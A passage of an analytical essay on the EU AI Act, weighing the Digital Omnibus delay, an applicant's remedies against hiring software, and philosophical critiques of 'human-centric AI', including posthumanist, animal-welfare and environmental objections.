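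Article 27 probably doesn't help her. It requires public bodies, and private companies providing public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. It also covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. A city council using such a system to hire a warehouse supervisor would have to do the assessment, but a private logistics firm would not. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection impact assessments, and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, will supply a questionnaire.

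Of these provisions, only Article 86 lets her demand something from the employer, namely a clear and meaningful explanation of the software's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The explanation will not get her the job, but it may show that the software marked her down for a career break, which she could use to begin a discrimination claim.

Under Article 85, anyone who suspects an infringement can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises products on sale. The authority must take the complaint into account but does not have to give the complainant a decision. The right to complain is also modest under the Omnibus, which gives the AI Office exclusive supervision of some systems, including most of those built on a general-purpose model from the same company. These can include hiring software. If a national authority asks the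 AI Office to look into such a system, the office has four months to announce that it will use its powers or explain why not. If an individual complains, the office "may" act but has no deadline.

Fines under Article 99 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the main duties, including those on oversight, but the money doesn't go to the person affected. That tier of fines doesn't cover Articles 27 and 86, so national rules determine the penalty for skipping the assessment required by the first or refusing the explanation required by the second. The Omnibus is stricter on this point, because the AI Office can fine the companies it supervises for infringing any applicable provision, listed or not.

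### What the delay means for her

The Omnibus postponed the duties for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. If the rejection came today, Articles 14 and 27 would not yet apply. It is less clear whether Article 86 would. The legislators did not change its date, which suggests that they wanted it to apply now. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so an employer could argue that it owes no explanation until December 2027.

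Waiting may not help her either. Article 111 exempts companies from the Act for high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. The bans in Article 5 still apply. According to a recital, the exemption depends on when the first unit was sold, so a provider that sells one copy of its hiring software in November 2027 can go on selling the same version for years without meeting the new duties. Read literally, the exemption also frees employers from their duty to explain. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private employers have no such deadline.

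Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Companies that follow a harmonised standard, a technical specification that the EU has recognised for this purpose, are presumed to comply with the law. According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

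Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" (Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), presents it as an achievement that the main provisions and the risk-based approach remain. Both are right that the text of most duties has barely changed, but companies no longer have to ensure that their staff have sufficient AI literacy, only to take measures to support it. The timing of the duties matters more than their wording to someone turned down in 2027.

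The Omnibus also provides limited evidence of the phrase's effect. It delays the duties that would have protected the applicant by 16 months, but its first recital repeats that the Act promotes "human-centric and trustworthy AI", and the purpose clause is unchanged. The same law bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. The legislators justified this ban by human dignity and several articles of the Charter, and did not rely on the phrase "human-centric".

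### Whether the duties carry the phrase

A defender can reply that nobody needs to enforce the phrase if the Act has already turned it into duties. Georgios Pavlidis, a professor of EU law in Cyprus, argues this in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance* (2026). He calls Article 1 a "normative compass" and concludes that judges and officials must interpret all the later rules in light of fundamental rights. He supports this with specific provisions of the Act. Providers must identify risks to fundamental rights and check training data for harmful bias. A violation of rules that protect those rights can count as a "serious incident", as can deaths and damage to infrastructure. Authorities can order companies to correct or withdraw a system that endangers people's rights.

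This would help the applicant in at least one way. The provider of a system in a listed use can avoid the high-risk category by arguing that the system poses no significant risk. But Pavlidis notes that this exemption does not apply to systems that profile people. Software that ranks candidates on their personal characteristics profiles them, so its provider could not use the exemption.

His inference from Article 1 goes further than the text, which does not rank its aims, but the rest of his argument doesn't depend on it. Article 10 would require providers to look for bias even if Article 1 did not exist. He also acknowledges that few deployers have to carry out rights assessments, that human oversight may not scale to large numbers of automated decisions, and that people will find it hard to challenge a decision when the company holds most of the information.

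Smuha and Yeung argue that the Act leaves critical regulatory tasks largely to providers, without adequate oversight or effective redress. They trace this to the Commission's 2020 White Paper, which proposed to regulate AI much as the EU regulates toys, radio equipment and fertilisers. Under this model, a manufacturer checks its product against requirements, declares that it conforms and sells it. The 2021 proposal kept the model and gave no rights to the people on whom companies use AI. Parliament later pressed for remedies and rights assessments, but Smuha and Yeung regard its added references to democracy and the rule of law as "little more than rhetorical flourishes", because the Act was still based on product safety.

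The hiring software example supports them. Of the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor, so the company that sells the ranking software also certifies it. If CEN and CENELEC publish a standard on human oversight and the EU recognises it, software that follows the standard will be presumed to satisfy Article 14. A technical committee would then largely decide what it means for people to stay in control of a machine. Smuha and Yeung also criticise the role of standards bodies in enforcement. Regulators can still investigate, and a court can reject the presumption, but somebody first has to notice a problem.

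Pavlidis describes what companies must do, and Smuha and Yeung ask who will check that they do it. The accounts are compatible, but on present evidence Smuha and Yeung's question is more serious for enforcement.

Checking is difficult even for a well-funded regulator. André Calero Valdez and colleagues, who study how people interact with computers, argue in *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (2024) that the Act needs robust methods for assessing AI systems and their effects on people. Without such methods, they expect rushed and ambiguous implementation that repeats mistakes made with the GDPR. An inspector can easily confirm that the hiring software has an override button. But if recruiters override 1% of its rankings, the inspector can't tell from that figure whether the software is excellent or the recruiters have stopped thinking. To find out, the inspector would have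 to plant some bad rankings and see who caught them.

### The rights groups' alternative

Digital rights organisations had wanted a different kind of law from the start. When the HLEG's Guidelines came out in April 2019, Access Now, whose staff member Fanny Hidvégi sat on the HLEG, called on the EU to move on from ethics to human rights. In *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* (2021), Access Now objected to the plan to match duties to levels of risk. It argued that people have their rights whatever the risk category, so a company that wants to use a system should first have to show that it does not violate those rights.

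European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of such organisations, coordinated a joint statement by more than a hundred groups in November 2021. They asked for rights assessments by deployers, a right to an explanation, a right to complain and obtain a remedy, and a role for public interest organisations in bringing complaints. The final Act contains a version of most of these, so the criticism that it gives people no rights, accurate in 2021, is out of date. Critics can still object that few private companies must carry out the assessment and that a complaint need not lead to a decision.

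Karen Yeung had set out a fuller design with Andrew Howes and Ganna Pogrebna in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centered Design, Deliberation, and Oversight* (2020). Developers would consider human rights at every stage, consult the people affected, test systems before and after release, and keep records that could serve as evidence. An independent body with legal powers would investigate and punish violations. The term "human rights-centred" resembles "human-centric", but its standard comes from existing human rights norms and is applied by somebody outside the company.

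A law of this kind would let the applicant ask for an explanation whatever the software's risk category and whenever the provider first sold it. The private employer would have to assess the software's effect on applicants' rights before using it. If she complained, the authority would have to give her a decision, which she could challenge in court. She could also claim compensation without proving how the software worked. Such a law would cost more, because companies would have to justify many harmless systems. Judges would still have to balance her rights against the employer's freedom to run a business.

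The usual reply is that other laws already give her most of this. Under the GDPR she can ask for information about the logic of an automated decision, complain to an authority that must tell her the outcome, and claim damages. If the ranking in effect decided her case, the *SCHUFA* judgment may help her demand that a person review it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled for an Austrian who had failed an automated credit check for a mobile phone contract. The ruling entitles people in that position to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. EU equality law can shift the burden of proof to an employer once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination.

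People can also rely on the Charter, even against some private employers. In *Egenberger* (2018), a church organisation in Germany had turned down a job applicant who belonged to no church. The Court held that the Charter's ban on religious discrimination by itself gave her a right she could enforce against the organisation. Article 1 of the AI Act creates no comparable right.

So the reply is largely right about discrimination and personal data. It is weaker when the software is merely bad, for instance when it ranks people by the layout of their CVs. Such software may not disadvantage any protected group, and if a recruiter really makes the decisions, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply. The GDPR may also change. In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the Commission proposed amending both the GDPR and the AI Act to cut compliance costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining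 Digital Omnibus*). EDRi and more than a hundred other organisations protested that month that the package as a whole would be the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. The AI part that became law in July 2026 is narrower.

Almost none of these complaints are about the words "human-centric". Access Now and EDRi object to the risk categories and weak remedies, and Smuha and Yeung object to self-certification. These objections would stand even if Parliament had never added the phrase to Article 1. Critics of the phrase itself say that nobody can enforce it. They are right, and would still be right if the Act were much stricter.

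## Whether putting humans at the centre is the wrong starting point

Some critics would reject the phrase "human-centric AI" even if a court could enforce it, because they object to what it puts at the centre. They make three complaints that are often mixed together: the phrase is empty, since all technology should serve people; it neglects animals and the environment; and the "human" in it resembles some people much more than others. A sharper definition would address the first complaint, but neglected animals need protection of their own, and people whom the law overlooks need the rights that others already have.

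### Floridi's complaint about a word

Floridi (2021) makes the first two complaints in *The European Legislation on AI*, a letter written a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Floridi, a philosopher and former member of the HLEG, calls "human-centric" anachronistic and "both trivially true and dangerously ambiguous". He argues that it is trivially true because any technology must serve humanity and its needs, and dangerous because it seems to mean "anthropocentric", when the planet has suffered from people's belief that everything must be at their service. That historical claim is contested, as the title of Droz's *Anthropocentrism as the scapegoat of the environmental crisis* (2022) suggests.

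The two complaints concern different readings of "human-centric". The term can mean that technology should serve people, which is close to a truism, or that everything, including rivers and other species, should serve people, which is a disputed moral claim.

The principle that AI should serve people is a truism, yet products can violate it. A gambling app that learns when a player is about to quit and offers a free bet at that moment serves its owner at the player's expense. But the principle doesn't tell developers where persuasion becomes exploitation. They need more specific limits, just as engineers need load limits even though everyone agrees that bridges should stay up.

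Floridi thought the vision behind the proposal was sound despite the "unfortunate and obsolete terminology". He praised its basis in dignity and fundamental rights, and its emphasis on using AI against pollution and climate change. He also approved of its stress on human oversight, because responsibility for an AI system rests entirely with the people who design, make, sell and use it. He most wanted the proposal to improve redress for people harmed by AI systems. His objection to "human-centric" was therefore about the label, and the Commission could have met it by choosing another one.

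### Krištofík's argument against the idea itself

In *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Andrej Krištofík, a legal scholar at Masaryk University in Czechia, argues that the fault lies in the view of humans and machines behind the phrase "human-centric AI", so a new label would not satisfy him.

He begins with the Guidelines, the Commission's Communication and the Act, and finds that all three pair a human who chooses and controls with a machine that the human must keep in check. The Guidelines present the human-centric approach as a way to build trust, so AI appears from the start as an outsider that has to earn it. He takes the Guidelines' phrase "human ecosystem" to mean that other living beings matter only as far as they sustain people.

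Krištofík's method is critical posthumanism, which questions the sharp line between humans and everything else and asks whom "the human" leaves out. It is not a programme for enhancing human bodies, and Krištofík does not argue that AI is conscious or should have legal personhood. He follows the legal theorist Jannice Käll, who wants lawyers to notice distinctions such as human and non-human and ask what purpose they serve, without necessarily abolishing them. He also adopts the philosopher Rosi Braidotti's claim that the "human" of Western law is really a rational, property-owning individual, usually a man.

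Krištofík draws his alternative from Floridi's older work on information ethics, which holds that everything that exists has an informational character and therefore some inherent value, and that no being ranks above the others in advance. He combines this with Braidotti's ideas into an "ontocentric" approach, which starts from whatever exists instead of from humans. Law would treat people, machines and the environment as parts of a network that shape one another. He insists that dignity, autonomy and fundamental rights would survive and even be safer, because people depend on the network.

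He says Ugo Pagallo also recommends an ontocentric approach and blames the human-centric one for the "mess" in environmental regulation. Nandita Biswas Mellamphy introduced a posthumanist critique of "human-centric AI" earlier, in a 2021 essay.

Krištofík's use of Floridi's letter is less convincing than his use of the philosophy. He quotes "anachronistic" and "trivially true" but leaves out "dangerously ambiguous". He takes "anachronistic" to mean that the approach cannot cope with technology that blurs the line between human thought and computation, but Floridi was worried about the environment. In the same letter, Floridi describes AI as a technology for performing tasks and endorses human oversight, which is the view that Krištofík attacks.

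This kind of conceptual argument can expose assumptions that the drafters never defended, such as the "unique" moral status of humans in the HLEG's definition. But Krištofík also claims that this assumption "systematically forecloses" the Act's own environmental aims. Only the history of the drafts or the conduct of regulators could confirm that causal claim.

### What the proposal would change

His rereading of Article 14, on human oversight, is the clearest test. He thinks oversight should mean accountability shared across the network, not control by one sovereign person. In practice, developers would have transparency duties, the system would be monitored continuously, and everyone involved in its use would need a wider understanding of it.

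Krištofík proposes transparency and monitoring duties that largely repeat those already in the Act. If a benefits office uses software to flag possible fraud, for example, the provider must give the office instructions that explain the system's capabilities and limits, and both must monitor its performance after the sale. Krištofík's conclusion goes further, rejecting the assumption that humans must always be in control and calling for AI to operate without "rigid oversight". He does not say whether this means removing the official who can overrule a fraud flag, which would take a protection away from the claimant, or keeping the official, which would leave Article 14 much as it is.

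He is addressing a real problem, since people often cannot meaningfully supervise a system they don't understand. He cites a study by Francesco Gualdi and Antonio Cordella, which in his account found that accountability improved when courts built AI fully into their workflow instead of treating it as an outside tool. A ministry of justice could act on that finding without taking any view on the moral standing of software.

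One of his proposals would create a new duty by making environmental impact assessment part of AI regulation from the outset. But a legislature that cared only about people could pass the same rule, since people need clean air and water.

The ontocentric view is harder to apply when interests conflict. An AI system running a dam in a dry August, for example, may have to choose between holding water back for a town and releasing it to save the fish downstream. On the ontocentric view, the residents, the fish, the river and the control software all have inherent value, with no ranking fixed in advance. Krištofík answers that human and environmental flourishing depend on each other. That may be true over decades, but the operator has to decide this week. A defender could say that equal value is only a starting point that stronger claims override, but would then have to explain what makes a claim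 stronger. Krištofík also treats innovation and protection as goals that each require the other, which does not help a regulator decide whether to delay a product by six months.

Theories that do rank interests have their own difficulties. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three recent books, considers the possibility that insects are sentient. If sentience is what counts, their combined interests might outweigh human ones. Few parliaments would legislate on that basis. The human-centric approach at least suggests an answer in the dam case, though critics dispute whether it is the right one.

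### Who counts as human

The objection that "human" is understood too narrowly doesn't depend on any view about animals or software. Krištofík cites John Williams, who studied the debate on "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons and found that it treats the human as a rational, rights-holding individual and overlooks the people "living under the drones". Krištofík suspects the AI Act of something similar, because its risk categories, rights assessments and discrimination rules assume a universal person whose interests they serve equally.

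This is too sweeping as a description of the Act. Article 27 requires deployers who carry out a rights assessment to identify the groups their system is likely to affect, and Article 9 requires providers to consider children and other vulnerable people. Krištofík does not name anyone whom the Act leaves out.

The AI Act protects asylum seekers less than employees and students from emotion recognition. Article 5 bans AI that infers people's emotions at work and in schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The ban does not extend to borders, where the Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk, although an asylum seeker facing an interview has less power than most employees. High-risk systems for policing, migration and asylum are also registered in a part of the EU's database that the public cannot see. In 2019 the Commission wrote that AI should empower "citizens", a word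 that does not cover asylum seekers.

The obvious remedy is to extend the ban to borders, which would make the Act more human-centric. The complaint is therefore better understood as a demand that the EU's human-centric approach cover everyone. It does not support putting machines on the same footing as people.

### Counting animals in ethics documents

Evidence beyond the EU's own texts supports the complaint about animals and nature. *Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Owe and Baum, 2021) examines how often people who work on AI value nonhumans for their own sake. According to Owe's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2021), the study found no attention to nonhumans in 76 of 84 sets of AI ethics principles, 40 of 45 projects to develop artificial general intelligence, 38 of 44 chapters in one handbook of AI ethics, and 13 of 17 chapters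 in another collection. The remaining chapters in both books dealt only with the moral status of AI itself, so neither book gave dedicated attention to animals or ecosystems.

Owe and Baum argue that putting humans at the centre is an unfair bias, because people value life and welfare in humans, and animals have both. They point to the Montréal Declaration, a Canadian set of principles, under which AI must permit the growth of the well-being of "all sentient beings". But in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, they set aside how much weight nonhumans should have against humans, so their argument shows that a dam operator should consider the fish but not how much the fish should count.

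For *Anthropocentrism and Environmental Wellbeing in AI Ethics Standards*, Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2023) collected 146 standards published between 2011 and 2021, excluding those in foreign languages, and recorded whether each called itself human-centred or used an equivalent wording. About 27% did. Every standard expressed concern for humans, and 26% mentioned nonhumans. The threshold for a mention was low. An industry paper on automated driving met it by treating natural landscapes as a condition that the vehicles must cope with. The study also found that 69% had a core principle about human benefit or respect and 20% had one that covered nonhumans, but it is inconsistent about what the 69% is a share of. One passage gives both figures as shares of the standards that have core principles, and another gives the 69% as a share of all standards.

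The human-centred standards mentioned nonhumans less often than the other standards did, and none had a core principle devoted to nonhumans alone. Rigley and colleagues distinguish strong anthropocentrism, the view that only humans matter for their own sake, from a moderate form, the view that nonhumans do too but humans matter more. They conclude that most of the human-centred standards fit the strong form.

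That conclusion infers a lot from what the documents omit. A fire code that mentions only people does not imply that animals are worthless. The type of issuer may also explain the correlation, since private companies used the phrase more than most other issuers and mentioned nonhumans least. A company may leave nature out of its code because it is writing about its customers, whether or not it uses the phrase. The researchers compared types of issuer but did not separate their effect from that of the phrase. Their list of human-centred standards even includes the HLEG's Guidelines, whose requirements include environmental well-being.

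The two surveys also don't confirm each other independently, because both draw on the same 2019 collection of 84 documents. They show that AI ethics documents mostly left out animals and nature up to about 2021, but they can't show that the word "human-centric" was the reason. They don't cover the AI Act, which came later.

In 2022, Peter Singer, the philosopher of animal ethics, and Yip Fai Tse argued that AI ethics should consider animals. *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI* credits the pair with beginning to correct the field's neglect of animals. Faunalytics' *Bringing Animals Into AI Ethics* describes such an argument, which covers technologies from search engines to facial recognition and identifies four neglected ethical issues.

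The AI Act leaves a gap for animals, because the list of high-risk systems in Annex III contains no use on them. If a poultry farm installed cameras and software to watch 30,000 birds, the system would not be high-risk, even though it could help the farm spot disease earlier or crowd more birds into the same shed. It would be high-risk if the farm used it to evaluate the workers in the shed. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union recognises animals as sentient beings and requires full regard for their welfare in several policies, including the internal market, on which the Act is based. But no article of the Act turns this into a duty.

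### Whether the Act protects the environment

Defenders can answer the objection about nature by pointing out that the Guidelines ask for consideration of the environment and other living beings, and that Article 1 of the Act names environmental protection. Krištofík dismisses the Article 1 reference as a late addition, although Parliament's version already included it. A better question is which duties the texts attach to these references.

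| Subject | Parliament's amendments, June 2023 | Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management for high-risk systems | Providers assess risks to the environment as well as to people | Providers assess risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (Article 9) |
| Assessment by deployers | Includes foreseeable harm to the environment | Covers harm to people (Article 27) |
| Energy use of high-risk systems | Systems must be able to record it | The Commission must request standards on it (Article 40) |
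| Energy use of general-purpose models | Developers of the underlying models must work to reduce it | Most providers must document it for regulators, if only as an estimate (Article 53 and Annex XI) |
| Serious environmental damage by a high-risk system | The provider must report it | The provider must report it (Articles 3 and 73) |

Companies still have two binding duties, both concerning information. They must document a model's energy consumption and report serious damage. Under Article 95, they may adopt voluntary codes on environmental sustainability. By August 2028, the Commission must report on energy-efficiency standards for general-purpose models and consider whether binding measures are necessary.

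A defender could still argue that Article 9 covers the environment through fundamental rights. Recital 48 supports this reading, because it includes a "fundamental right to a high level of environmental protection" among the things to consider when assessing how severe a harm is. But this is only a recital, and the Charter article behind it requires the EU to integrate environmental protection into its policies, without giving people who live near a data centre a claim against the company that runs it.

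So the reply holds for the Act's aims but is weak for its duties. The drafts are just as much a problem for Krištofík's argument. Parliament was the main sponsor of the human-centric idea and put "human-centric" into Article 1, but it also proposed many environmental rules, including requirements that companies assess environmental risks and cut energy use. This suggests that the idea does not prevent environmental rules. Negotiations with the Council weakened the proposed duties but left the phrase in.

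### Who answers for the machine

In *Human Experience and AI Regulation* (2024), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson defends human-centred law on different grounds. She recalls that people used to object to AI ethics that ignored the AI's own interests. Now, she writes, those who call for human-centring usually mean it as the opposite of centring on corporations or governments. This meaning gives the phrase content that Floridi's truism lacks, because it gives a reason to object to the gambling app and to a state that watches everyone.

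Her case against machine interests is practical. Any interests a machine had would exist only because of a design decision, such as not backing up its memory. Companies could use these supposed interests to evade liability for their products. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected what it took to be a similar argument from Air Canada, that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares.

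Bryson adds that human justice can hold only adult humans to account, since penalties work only on social beings that understand them. Fines on companies fit this view as long as the people in charge care about the money. This is a problem for Krištofík's shared accountability, because when a network of developers, officials and software wrongly accuses a claimant of fraud, someone specific has to correct the record and pay compensation.

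Bryson is closer to the critics on nature than her defence of human-centring suggests. She writes that, in the context of the United Nations, human-centring increasingly includes sustainability and biodiversity, because people depend on a healthy environment and cannot redesign the planet as easily as a product. Strong anthropocentrists could accept this argument, which protects the birds in the shed only if their suffering matters to some human.

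Bryson's earlier paper, *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), described law as persuading humans to behave in ways that give humans lasting security. On this description, humans both owe the duties and benefit from them. Her argument about accountability supports only the claim that humans owe the duties. Under laws against animal cruelty, people already owe duties that benefit animals. The EU could do the same for AI by requiring the poultry farm to use its cameras to reduce disease and crowding, and fining the farmer who did not.
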